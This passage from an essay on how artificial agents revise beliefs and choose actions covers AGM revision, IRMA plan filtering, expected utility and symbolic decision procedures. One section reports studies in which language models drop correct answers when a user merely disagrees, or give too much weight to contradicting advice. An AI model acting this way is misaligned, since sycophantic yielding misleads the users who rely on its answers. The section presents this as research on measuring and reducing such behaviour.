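The first version of the library system was very slow and could handle only a small range of problems. *Belief revision and dialogue management in information retrieval* (Logan, Reece and colleagues, 1994) describes further development and testing of the system. It reports that some features of the belief theory "presented problems", but that the theory could capture the characteristics of conversations between users and librarians. The system still had very little knowledge, so this is evidence that the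 theory can be used to control a dialogue, but weaker evidence that it would work on a larger scale.

### A theory in which the hearer has no choice

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM, after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in a 1985 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM and the theories developed from it still form the core of the subject.

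In AGM, an agent's beliefs form a set K that contains all of its own logical consequences. To revise K by a new sentence p, the agent first removes enough beliefs that K no longer implies that p is false. It then adds p and everything that now follows:

K∗p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here K∗p is the revised set, ÷ stands for removing a sentence, + for adding one, and ¬p for the negation of p. AGM also lays down conditions that any revision should meet. One of these is the success postulate, that the new sentence is always in the revised set:

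p ∈ K∗p

The postulate applies regardless of who said p, how firmly they said it, or what the agent believed before. If J followed it, she would believe the hesitant assistant as readily as the proprietor. If the proprietor then remembered an unpaid invoice, J would believe in the bill again, because she would always believe whoever spoke last. She would also have to accept a contradiction if she were told one, and because a contradiction implies every sentence, she would then believe everything. The helpful hearer of the early dialogue programs also believed whatever it was told, but those programs required the speaker to be right.

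An AGM agent can choose which of its old beliefs to give up. Suppose J believes that the garage has finished the work and that it always charges for finished work. If she learns that there is no bill, she has to drop one of these beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed that agents rank their beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", meaning their value in inquiry or deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. A general law usually explains more than a single fact, so J would normally keep her belief that the garage always charges and give up her belief that the work is finished. Entrenchment resembles Galliers's connectivity, but it applies only once the agent is committed to accepting the new sentence.

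AGM's success postulate is harmless if p stands for something the agent has already decided to accept. It is also harmless if p is the sentence "The assistant said that there is nothing to pay", which J can accept without believing the assistant. But both readings leave out the step from hearing a claim to believing it, which Galliers set out to explain.

### Letting the hearer refuse

Logicians have since developed "non-prioritized" theories, in which new information doesn't automatically take priority over old beliefs. One example is credibility-limited revision. The agent has a set C of sentences that it finds credible, and it revises only when the new sentence belongs to C:

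K?p = K∗p if p is in C

K?p = K otherwise

Credibility-limited revision replaces the success postulate with a weaker condition called relative success. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) explains that under this condition, the agent either accepts the new sentence or keeps its prior beliefs. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) defines several operators for agents that ignore any message that would destabilize their beliefs, giving up success to stay consistent.

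Another operator, selective revision, lets the agent accept part of a message. A function f turns the sentence p into a weaker sentence f(p), and the agent revises its beliefs by f(p) instead of p. In Walker's example, the speaker who hears "There's a man in the garage" and answers "There's something in the garage" could be doing this.

Credibility-limited revision lets the hearer reject what she is told, but it can't reproduce J's behavior. The assistant and the proprietor told her the same thing, and C contains sentences without recording who said them. If "There is nothing to pay" is in C, J believes the assistant straight away. If it isn't, she ignores the assistant, and because her beliefs are unchanged, she then ignores the proprietor too. Galliers's program avoids the problem by storing each observation with its source, so that the same sentence from two people counts as two assumptions.

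The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to repair the logic, using "improvement" operators that make a sentence more plausible without yet making the agent believe it. The assistant's remark could then leave J's beliefs unchanged but make her easier to persuade next time. The advantage of the logical theories is their generality. Logicians can prove which operators satisfy which conditions, whereas Galliers's ranking of endorsements is a set of rules of thumb, and moving one entry by one step would change whether J believes the assistant.

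### How language models respond to contradiction

Language models also have to respond when a user contradicts them, but nobody has given them an explicit procedure like Galliers's. Researchers call a model's tendency to give way to the user "sycophancy", but a model may also change its answer because the user gave it a good reason. A helpful agent would change its answer with or without a reason, while an autonomous agent should resist bare disagreement and still respond to evidence. An experiment therefore needs to measure both resistance to bare disagreement and response to evidence.

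Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, did this with four small models that anyone can download. They took questions from four collections, which covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics. When a model answered correctly, the user replied that they thought the answer was something else and asked whether the model was sure. When a model answered wrongly, it received a note supporting the correct answer, either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion. The averages across the four collections were:

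| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user voiced the same note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 comes closest to an autonomous agent. The two Llama models abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when they had evidence. But the notes given as evidence always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would get a perfect score for updating. A test of whether models weigh evidence would also need some misleading notes.

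The last column looks like an effect of endorsement, since the same words were less persuasive when they came from the user. But a model that ranks the user below a reference note should usually resist a user who offers no support, and the Llama models gave in more than 70 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues pressed the model only on questions it had answered correctly, where we would expect more resistance. A stable ranking of sources doesn't easily explain both results.

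They also tried to train the models to stand firm, using pairs of better and worse replies. On the fact-checking questions, this made Llama 3.1 abandon correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct wrong answers 53.7 points less often after a reference note. When they trained for resistance and openness together, 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question collection still failed to improve on both. The parts of the network behind the two behaviors overlapped substantially. In Galliers's program, a designer could lower the endorsement of unsupported disagreement without changing anything else. In these models, the willingness to change an answer for bad reasons seems to be partly the same disposition as the willingness to change it for good ones, so it is hard to reduce the first without also reducing the second.

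How far should a contradiction move an agent if the source is fairly reliable? Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, set up a task where this has a definite answer. A model, usually Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then saw the answer of another model, along with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree as they liked. If the model's confidence in its first answer is c and the adviser's accuracy is a, then after disagreement Bayes's rule gives a new confidence of:

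c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

A model that is 75 percent confident in its answer should still be about 56 percent confident after an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, so it should keep its answer. Disagreement from an adviser with 50 percent accuracy should not change the model's confidence, because such an adviser is guessing.

Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. They also found that Gemma kept its first answer more often when it could see it. It changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the first answer was visible, compared with 32.5 percent when the researchers hid it. Some of this gap may be ordinary variation, because a model that can't see its first answer has to answer afresh. The figures also cover all changes of answer, including those from wrong to right.

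Sticking to a visible earlier answer resembles conservation, since under conservation an agent with no advice to consider would do the same. But seeing its earlier answer also made the model more confident in it, whereas conservation only breaks ties and never strengthens a belief. The effect is closer to the small advantage that Galliers's program gives old conclusions when it rebuilds from the database. That advantage is too small to outrank a definite statement from someone else.

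A contradiction can also be useful without containing any evidence, because it may prompt the agent to check. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven models about 760,000 times, with and without a single line of disagreement from the user, to measure the line's effect. In one task, the model had to track two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and decide whether one ended above a threshold.

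Two Anthropic models responded to disagreement very differently, in ways that a simple count of changed answers would miss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15 percent of its replies when the user didn't disagree, and in 70 to 91 percent under four of the six polite forms of disagreement. Between 85 and 94 percent of those replies ended with the correct answer. The model used a weak challenge as a reason to look for better information. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched answers without showing any working. When the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, it switched 68 to 75 percentage points more often than without the opinion, and it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

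Models were less likely to change firmly held answers, as Galliers's idea of strength would suggest. On a set of moral questions, a contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's repeated answers were divided than when they always agreed. It had no effect on Claude Opus 5 in either case.

Huang and Zhang also tested whether written reasoning protects an answer. In the arithmetic task, they replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply with one they had written. When the reply contained a full and correct derivation, disagreement made the model abandon the right answer only 4 to 6 points more often than it otherwise would have. When the reply gave only the result, the increase was 17 to 32 points. A derivation with a mistake also protected the wrong answer it led to, at least against users who disputed the answer without proposing another. Correct derivations no longer clearly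 protected answers on fresh problems, so this pattern may not be general. But it matches the weakness of putting connectivity first, since a belief with many supporting steps can be hard to dislodge whether or not the steps are right.

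## How an agent finds, filters and compares options

An agent can't compare every possible action in the time it has. In the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues, the agent's existing plans reduce the number of options it has to compare. Later writers call this design IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), although Cariani couldn't find the name in the original paper.

An IRMA agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately, and organizes its intentions into plans. It also has a plan library of recipes for achieving particular effects under particular conditions. Having a recipe doesn't commit the agent to using it, just as someone can know how to make lasagna without planning to make it.

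### Where the options come from

The means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete the agent's unfinished plans, such as going to the library or the bookstore for a book the agent intends to read. It can do this early or late, but it has to act once a plan is in danger of becoming "means-end incoherent", meaning that the plan lacks steps the agent believes it needs by then. Someone who intends to read the book tonight has to think about where to get it before the shops close. Bratman and colleagues leave open how an agent could detect this danger without much computation. The reasoner also won't propose an option, such as borrowing the book from a colleague, if the plan library has no recipe for it.

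Other options come from the opportunity analyzer, which responds to changes that the agent perceives. These options don't have to serve anything the agent already intends. A change may offer an unexpected way to satisfy a desire or let the agent avoid an unexpected threat. The analyzer depends on perception, so an agent that doesn't notice smoke in the corridor won't consider leaving the building.

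Morris and colleagues report that people think of candidate actions by drawing on "cached" values, which generalize from how well actions turned out in the past. They then choose among the candidates using what they know about the present situation. This keeps the list short, but presumably an action that is usually poor may not come to mind when it would be best.

### Removing options without weighing them

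Both kinds of proposal go to the compatibility filter, which passes on those that seem compatible with the agent's existing plans, regardless of how good they are. An agent with a meeting at one o'clock therefore doesn't weigh the merits of a film that starts at one.

The filter removes more options when plans are more detailed. Suppose an agent plans to spend all her cash at lunch. That plan conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with one that leaves the method of payment open, because she can still use a credit card. An agent keeps more options by putting off the details of her plans.

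The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. One way is to check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends. For an important class of cases, a program can do this in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the number of intentions.

Quick checks make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through options that are incompatible with the agent's plans, and "clogged" if it blocks options that are compatible. A leaky filter makes the agent waste time weighing incompatible options. A clogged filter's mistakes are probably harder to notice, because the agent never examines the blocked options.

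Filtering can still be worthwhile. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack simulated agents that carried tiles around a changing grid. An agent that filtered strongly scored higher than one that stopped to weigh every change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest environments.

Textbook versions of the design use "filter" differently. In the program that Payne presents, a function called "options" generates alternatives and a function called "filter" chooses among them. The IRMA filter only limits which alternatives the agent can choose from.

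### Letting an option back in

If the filter blocked every conflicting option, the agent could never change its plans. IRMA therefore has a filter override, which runs alongside the compatibility filter and specifies when the agent should consider a conflicting option anyway.

Suppose a school phones a parent during a meeting to say that her child is ill. Leaving at once conflicts with her plan to stay, so the compatibility filter blocks it. A sensible override would respond to any news about the child's health by making her reconsider the plan and weigh leaving against staying. She might still decide to stay, perhaps because someone else can collect the child.

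Cariani explains why the override has to use less computation than deliberation and why it has to be fallible. If it used as much computation, the agent could deliberate about every option and wouldn't need a filter. If it always predicted what deliberation would choose, the agent could adopt whatever the override let through without deliberating. Making the override more sensitive means the agent misses fewer good options but wastes more time on options it will reject.

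Bratman and colleagues don't specify the override's conditions. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, tested a version of the design in a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles. As Cariani describes their rule, the override lets in a new hole if it is worth enough more than the one the agent is already trying to fill:

points(new) − points(current) > v

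Here v is a threshold that the experimenter sets. The rule takes little computation because the agent can see the points, but Cariani objects that it suits only this task. Replacing points with the overall desirability of each option would make the rule general, but the agent would then have to do most of the deliberation just to decide whether to deliberate.

His own solution is to compare options on single factors that the agent can assess at almost no cost, such as price or distance. Each factor d has its own threshold τ, and the override lets in an option if at least one factor passes this test:

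d(new) − d(current) > τ

This is a sensible compromise, but it can miss an option that is slightly better in every respect, because no single difference would pass its threshold even if together they made the option much better. Cariani thinks simulations should compare his rule with the alternatives.

### Preferences and why goals are not enough

The deliberation process receives the options that survived the filter and any that the override let in. It weighs them and turns its choice into an intention. It can fail by taking too long or by working from poor estimates of what each option would lead to. Bratman and colleagues deliberately leave the method of weighing open. Doyle describes the standard theory, which begins with preferences.

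Write A ≾ B if the agent considers B at least as good as A. For any options A, B and C, the theory requires:

- Completeness: A ≾ B or B ≾ A.
- Consistency: if A ≾ B, the agent does not strictly prefer A to B.
- Transitivity: if A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C.

Without these conditions, an agent could prefer the bookstore to the library, borrowing to the bookstore, and the library to borrowing. Whichever it picked, it would rather have picked something else. The conditions rule out such cycles and guarantee that any finite list of options has a best one, though several may tie.

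An agent whose preferences meet these conditions can represent them with a utility function, which gives better options higher numbers. At this stage, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 express the same preferences as 1, 50 and 1,000. Doyle compares these numbers to places in a line, since the tenth smallest person in a room isn't necessarily twice as tall as the fifth smallest.

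An agent can't always choose between options using goals alone. A goal separates the outcomes an agent wants from those it doesn't, but it doesn't rank the outcomes within either group. If the goal is to have a book by this evening, a trip to either the library or the bookstore may achieve it. Adding the goal of spending no money doesn't settle the choice, because the library is free but the bookstore is more likely to have the book. The agent also has to know how much each advantage matters.

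Doyle finds the same gap in a principle that the AI researcher Allen Newell proposed in 1982. Under this principle, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. But the agent may know of several such actions, or have several goals that it can't achieve together. Newell added principles for these cases and acknowledged that they eventually led to the economic theory of choice.

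Goals still have an advantage over utilities, because a short list of goals gives an agent something to work on, while nobody could write down a utility for every conceivable circumstance. Doyle and Michael Wellman tried to connect goals to utilities by defining a goal as a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal. This definition explains how a goal can express a preference, but the agent still needs more information when other things aren't equal, as in the choice between the library and the bookstore.

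Doyle argues that economic rationality should also guide reasoning, since logic alone can't show which sound inferences are worth making. He thinks AI researchers who rejected logic as a complete guide to reasoning lacked an equally formal alternative. They relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and followed the advice "If it seems useful, do it!" without precisely defining usefulness. Utility provides a definition, by which a heuristic is useful if using it raises the expected utility of the agent's reasoning.

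### Choosing under uncertainty

An agent usually doesn't know exactly what an action will lead to. Decision theory handles this by giving each possible outcome a probability as well as a utility. The expected utility of an option A is then:

EU(A) = Σ p(S | A) × U(S)

Here S stands for a possible outcome, p(S | A) is its probability if the agent chooses A, and U(S) is its utility. The sum covers all the possible outcomes. In Doyle's example, an option has a 0.1 probability of an outcome worth 5 and a 0.9 probability of one worth 7:

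0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8

The agent should prefer this option to a guaranteed outcome worth 6.5, but not to a guaranteed outcome worth 7.

The utilities now have to represent more than the order of the outcomes. If an agent is choosing between the middle of three outcomes for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, changing the utilities from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 50 and 1,000 could change its choice. Replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, still leaves every choice the same, because it changes only the unit and the zero point, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

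An agent has to average utilities, not the quantities they depend on. Doyle gives the example of a population split evenly between tall adults and short children, where a bicycle sized for the average rider would suit almost no one.

In an essay published in 1931, after his death, Frank Ramsey showed how to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences among gambles, so the theory doesn't require anyone to measure utility directly. He began with a proposition whose truth the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose the agent prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails. The agent must then consider heads and tails equally likely. Further choices determine the other probabilities and how far apart the outcomes are in value.

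### One decision from start to finish

This example adapts one that Bratman and colleagues use to explain partial plans. The numbers are illustrative. An agent finishes a lecture at noon, has a meeting at one, and intends to read a certain book tonight. The means-end reasoner proposes going to the library or the bookstore during the lunch hour. Then a colleague emails, offering to lend the agent her copy if they meet at one, and the opportunity analyzer proposes accepting.

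The compatibility filter passes the library and the bookstore, because the agent can visit either before one. It blocks the colleague's offer, because the meeting starts at one. But the colleague is going to the same meeting and could hand over the book there. The filter compares only times, so it has removed an option that fits the agent's plans.

Suppose the override readmits any option that would save the agent at least $50. The offer can't save that much on a $20 book, so it stays out, and the agent deliberates only about the library and the bookstore.

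| Option | If the agent gets the book | If not | Expected utility | Reaches deliberation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.6 × 8 | 0.4 × 1 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Bookstore | 0.95 × 6 | 0.05 × 1 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Borrowing | 0.9 × 9 | 0.1 × 2 | 8.3 | No |

Finding the book at the bookstore is worth less than finding it at the library because the agent has to pay for it. But the bookstore is much more likely to have the book, so the expected value of going there is higher by 0.55. The agent forms an intention to go to the bookstore, and its means-end reasoner can start looking for a route.

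The agent deliberated correctly over the options it received, yet it ends up 2.55 worse off than if it had accepted the colleague's offer. The filter may still be well designed, because checking who will attend every meeting might take more time than it saves over hundreds of decisions. A fair assessment would compare the time the filter saves with the value of all the good options it blocks.

Lowering the override's threshold to $15 would let the offer reach deliberation, but might not help. IRMA would treat the offer as incompatible with the meeting, so deliberation would have to choose between them. An agent that assumed the conflict was real would probably keep the meeting and decline the colleague's offer. The agent also needs to check whether the conflict is real, and the 1988 outline doesn't include a step for this.

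### From a decision tree to an intention

In the example, an option became an intention because it had the highest expected utility. Rao and Georgeff (1991) formalized this step in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, aiming to combine the calculations of decision theory with a logic of beliefs, goals and intentions.

Their example is Phil, a politician with a seat in the House of Representatives. He can run for the House again, where he is sure to win, or run for the Senate, where he might lose. He can also retire, but doesn't seriously consider it. Before deciding, he can take an opinion poll on whether voters approve of his move to the Senate. The probability of a "yes" result is 0.42. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 to him, keeping his House seat 200, and losing the Senate race 100.

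Rao and Georgeff represent Phil's situation as a set of possible worlds, each with one past and a branching future. The branches within a world are the actions Phil can choose. The worlds differ in facts he doesn't know, which depend on the voters rather than on him. His probabilities therefore apply to worlds, and his payoffs apply to paths through them.

Decision theorists would usually draw the problem as a single decision tree, with decision nodes where Phil acts, chance nodes where something outside his control happens, and payoffs at the ends. Rao and Georgeff convert this tree into worlds by removing the chance nodes. For each possible result at a chance node, they make a copy of the tree in which that result is certain and record its probability. They repeat this until the trees contain only decisions and payoffs.

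Phil's tree turns into four worlds. For illustration, suppose he would win the Senate race with probability 0.7 after a "yes" and 0.3 after a "no". The probabilities in the table follow from these two figures.

| Poll result | Senate race | Probability of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Win | 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.294 |
| Yes | Lose | 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.126 |
| No | Win | 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.174 |
| No | Lose | 0.58 × 0.7 = 0.406 |

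In each world, Phil can still choose whether to take the poll and which seat to run for. After a "yes", running for the Senate has an expected value of 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 100 = 240, which is better than the 200 he would get from the House. After a "no", the Senate is worth only 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 100 = 160, so he should run for the House. Taking the poll and following its result is therefore worth:

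0.42 × 240 + 0.58 × 200 = 216.8

Without a poll, his overall chance of winning the Senate is 0.468, which makes the Senate race worth 193.6. He would run for the House instead, which is worth 200. So he should take the poll if it costs less than 16.8 on the same scale. Rao and Georgeff reach the same plan from their own figures, which include no cost for the poll.

The worlds Phil believes possible include branches in which he retires. His goal worlds are the same worlds without those branches, and his intention worlds keep only the remaining branches that he selected by deliberating. So Phil can't intend an action unless it is also among his goals and he believes it is open to him.

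He can't simply keep the best branch in each world, because he doesn't know which world he is in. In the world where the poll says "no" but he would have won, the best branch is the Senate race. Before the election, Phil can't tell this world from the one where he would have lost. His intention can depend on the poll result, which he will see in time, but not on the election result. The calculation on the decision tree respects this, because the poll comes before his choice of seat and the election comes after. In Rao and Georgeff's notation, one of the resulting intentions is:

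INTEND(INEVITABLE(◇((done(Poll) ∧ yes) ⊃ ◇done(Sen))))

INEVITABLE means "on every future path", ◇ means "eventually", and ⊃ means "if … then". The formula means Phil intends that, whatever else happens, he will run for the Senate if he takes the poll and the answer is "yes".

Phil would form a different intention if he used the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst outcome. The worst outcome of a Senate race is 100, whatever the poll result, and the House guarantees 200. Under maximin, Phil therefore forms an unconditional intention to run for the House, whether or not he takes the poll. Maximizing expected value gives him a conditional intention instead.

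Rao and Georgeff prove that the agent intends to keep open any plan the chosen rule selects as best. The theorem links a method of deliberation to the intentions it produces, but gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

The account also fits how earlier intentions limit later choices in IRMA. If Phil already intended to run for the Senate, his decision tree would contain no House branch, because that option would conflict with his intention. The tree might have come from a more general intention to be rich and famous, with means-end reasoning supplying the poll and the two races as possible ways to achieve it. But Rao and Georgeff take the tree as given, so their calculation can't restore a branch that an earlier step wrongly removed.

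### When the numbers are missing

The theory needs a probability for every relevant outcome and a preference between every pair of options. Doyle, who recommends the theory as a standard, accepts that agents facing realistic problems rarely have all this information, and that listing it might be impossible even if they did. Some of it may also be contradictory. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, suggested making each decision in a "small world" that distinguishes only the circumstances relevant to it. Phil's four worlds are an example. The agent then needs fewer probabilities and preferences, but someone still has to provide them.

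Fox and Krause (1991) take the objection further in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*. They worked on programs to help doctors make decisions, where it is hard to put a number on death or pain. A drug may be painless and cheap and let the patient stay at home, while surgery succeeds more often but may reduce the patient's quality of life later. Fox and Krause doubt that a single number can represent such different considerations.

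Doyle also takes seriously the view, held by some philosophers, that there are several ultimate goods with no common scale. A mathematical result related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting shows that, under conditions that look reasonable, the only general way to combine separate rankings that always gives a rational result is to let one of them decide everything. A doctor would have to rank treatments by survival alone, for example, however much pain they caused. To avoid this, someone has to decide how much of one good to trade for another, and the theory doesn't determine the answer.

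One reply is to let the agent's preferences and probabilities be incomplete. An agent may know that one outcome is more likely than another without knowing by how much, so many sets of numbers could fit what it knows. Doyle suggests calling a choice rational if it is best under every set that fits, and reasonable if it is best under at least one.

Suppose the agent in the book example doesn't know how likely the library is to have the book. If the probability is p, the library's expected utility is:

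8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p

The library beats the bookstore's 5.75 only if p is above about 0.68. If the agent knows only that p is between 0.5 and 0.8, both choices are reasonable but neither is rational. If it can establish that p is at most 0.6, the bookstore becomes the rational choice. Borrowing from the colleague, at 8.3, would beat the library even if the library were certain to have the book. The agent can settle some comparisons with very little information and can identify which missing fact would settle the others.

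Some decision theorists reply that incomplete beliefs and preferences are irrational, because a clever opponent could offer the agent a series of bets it was sure to lose. Doyle thinks these arguments have many weak points. When people meet a situation they have never considered, they try to work out what to believe and prefer rather than accuse themselves of irrationality. This seems right, but an agent that finds two options reasonable and has to act before learning more still needs a way to pick one.

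Fox and Krause's alternative is to reason about options without requiring numbers. They call this a symbolic decision procedure. It collects arguments for and against each option, where an argument consists of the claim it concerns, a sign showing how it bears on the claim, and its grounds, meaning the facts and theories behind it. The signs are "confirmed", "eliminated", "supported" and "opposed". The program then classifies each claim:

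- It is conceivable if no argument eliminates it.
- It is possible if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- It is plausible if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- It is confirmed if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

These categories are coarse. One argument favors the library, because it is free, and another counts against it, because the book may be out. The bookstore probably has the book but charges for it. Both options are therefore possible but not plausible, and the rules can't choose between them. Fox and Krause also describe a simpler method that picks the option with the highest ratio of arguments for to arguments against. The two options would tie under this method as well, and in other cases it would count a trivial inconvenience as heavily as a serious danger.

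A symbolic procedure can also recognize when a decision is needed and propose the options, as well as rank them. Fox and Krause complain that classical decision theory takes for granted both the options and the need to decide. In their approach, a program can contain a general description of a type of decision. The description for diagnosis might call for a decision when the program finds something abnormal and doesn't know the cause. It can also include instructions to propose possible causes as options and to stop once the program confirms one. The procedure therefore does some of the work of IRMA's means-end reasoner and opportunity analyzer.

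Two studies suggest that little is lost by leaving out the numbers. An earlier study by Fox and others compared two diagnostic programs on the records of about 400 patients, each with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program calculated probabilities from the symptoms. The other used simple rules, such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer". Both were right about 70 percent of the time, but the rule-based program used only half of the available symptom data. In a computer simulation, Chard found that a symbolic method differed from a probabilistic one only on uncommon diagnoses, those with a prior probability of 0.03 or less.

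These results show that an agent can sometimes do without precise probabilities. They are weaker evidence that it can do without utilities, because both studies tested the programs' diagnoses, not their choice of treatment. The exception for uncommon diagnoses could also matter more than one would expect from its frequency. A rare disease may be the most dangerous one to miss, and expected utility gives weight to unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

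Recording the grounds of each argument also lets an agent withdraw the argument if those grounds no longer hold. In the book example, a symbolic procedure could record that it eliminated the colleague's offer because the handover would clash with the meeting. When the agent learned that the colleague was going to the same meeting, it could withdraw that argument and reconsider the offer. IRMA's filter, as Bratman and colleagues outline it, keeps no such record.

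## Whether deciding what to believe and deciding what to do are one process

Galliers's program chooses among sets of beliefs by passing them through filters, while an IRMA agent chooses among actions by weighing their likely results. An agent that receives both claims and suggestions could keep these procedures separate, or it could treat accepting a belief as another choice and use a single theory of rational choice for both beliefs and actions.

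### Belief as a choice

Doyle takes the unified view. As Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, puts it, an agent should adopt an assumption if the expected utility of holding it is greater than that of not holding it. His model is the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who had to choose between believing in God and doubting:

| | God exists | God doesn't exist |
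|---|---|---|
| Believe | +∞ | −ε |
| Doubt | −∞ | +ε |

The infinite values stand for salvation and damnation, and ε for the few pleasures a believer gives up. If Pascal thinks there is any chance that God exists, believing has the higher expected utility.

The table compares the results of believing with the results of doubting, rather than the value of a world with God and a world without one. Doyle uses this difference to explain what is wrong with wishful thinking. A student who believes she will pass a test because failing would be terrible is comparing passing with failing. If she refuses to assume she will pass, because the assumption would make her slack off, she is comparing two states of belief, as the theory requires.

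People rarely calculate like this, and Doyle doesn't expect them to. Many of an agent's assumptions, such as that a garage charges for repairs, come from default rules, which he regards as decisions that someone has "compiled" in advance. A default makes sense when looking up the facts would be more trouble than an occasional mistake. Designers leave defaults out when even a brief mistake would be dangerous.

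The same reasoning justifies conservatism, the preference for keeping old beliefs, which Galliers uses to break ties. Doyle gives an economic reason for keeping a belief, which is that the agent will probably need it again and working it out afresh would take more effort than storing it. An agent may even be right to keep useless beliefs, if finding them would take more effort than the space saved is worth. Doyle points out that logic provides no reason to keep a belief, and that even its truth isn't enough, since an agent could fill its memory with tautologies.

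This view also treats conflicts between defaults as conflicts between preferences. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Doyle (1988) argues in *On Universal Theories of Defaults* that default rules express preferences among sets of possible conclusions, so an agent with both rules has inconsistent preferences about what to conclude. In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) argue that Arrow's theorem applies to criteria for choosing beliefs as well as to goods, so any general method of combining these criteria will sometimes give irrational results unless one criterion always wins. They conclude that we can't expect to improve much on rigid orders of priority, such as the order of Galliers's filters.

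On the unified view, an agent should sometimes believe what it expects to be false. Doyle imagines someone adrift in the middle of the Pacific. Rescue is unlikely, but people who despair die quickly, and those who are sure of being saved may survive long enough for a ship to find them. He concludes that the castaway is rational to believe each morning that rescue will come that day.

### Does the choice of beliefs lead to a regress?

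The philosopher John Pollock, in *Rational Cognition*, says that the unified view has been common in AI and that it is wrong. An agent deciding what to do has to take account of the facts of its situation, which it can access only through its beliefs. If forming a belief were also a practical decision, the agent would first need other factual beliefs, and would have to make a further decision to form each of those. Before J could decide whether to believe the garage, for example, she would have to decide what to believe about its honesty, and before that what to believe about the evidence for its honesty, and so on, so she would never form a first belief.

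This is a good argument against an agent that deliberates about every belief. But a similar regress arises when an agent deliberates about action, as Doyle recognizes. An agent that tries to decide rationally how long to think about a choice also has to decide how long to think about that, and so on. In practice, designers stop the regress with a well-chosen default at the first or second level, and nobody concludes from it that agents can't make practical decisions.

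A default can stop Pollock's regress too. Suppose an agent has a fixed policy of believing whatever it sees clearly. It can apply the policy without first believing that the policy is a good one. The policy can still be implicitly rational in Doyle's sense if it is the best one available. A designer may have chosen the policy, or the agent may have learned it from experience. The agent can also revise the policy later. If it has often misjudged distances in fog, it can decide to trust its eyes less in fog. That decision depends on beliefs the agent already has, so no infinite series follows.

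This reply weakens the unified view, however. An agent that follows a fixed policy doesn't deliberate about each belief it forms. In the terms of Doyle's own thesis, it only chooses its beliefs, like the customer with a list of ice cream flavors. The regress therefore refutes the claim that all belief formation is practical deliberation. It leaves open the weaker claim that we can judge policies for forming beliefs and policies for acting by the same standard, how much good they do.

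Pollock also considers the opposite way of merging the two, which treats deciding what to do as working out what one should do. The question "What should I do?" at least looks factual. He thinks this approach largely works, since an agent constructs plans with the same mechanisms it uses to form beliefs. But it leaves out the further decision to act on the conclusion. He concludes that the division is largely a matter of degree, depending on how directly a piece of thinking is connected with forming beliefs or with acting.

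### What to do about ties

Pollock also argues that evenly balanced reasons call for different responses in belief and in action. If Jones tells you that it is raining and Smith, whom you trust equally, tells you that it isn't, you should suspend judgment until you have more evidence. But Buridan's ass, the donkey in a medieval story, starves between two equally good bales of hay because it can't decide which to eat. It should just pick one. Pollock calls reasoning about belief "skeptical" and reasoning about action "credulous", and thinks this logical difference shows that they are two kinds of cognition.

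Doyle and Wellman reply that refusing to decide is also an option. Their donkey can eat nearby hay, eat tastier apples that are further away, or refuse to decide. It starves only if it refuses, so refusing is the worst of the three options. By the same reasoning, someone who hears from Jones and Smith can believe that it is raining, believe that it isn't, or suspend judgment. Suspending judgment is usually harmless, which could be why it is usually right.

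A small calculation makes the reply more precise. Let a true belief about the rain be worth g, let a false one cost c, and let suspending judgment be worth 0. If the chance of rain is one half, the expected utility of believing that it is raining is:

½g − ½c

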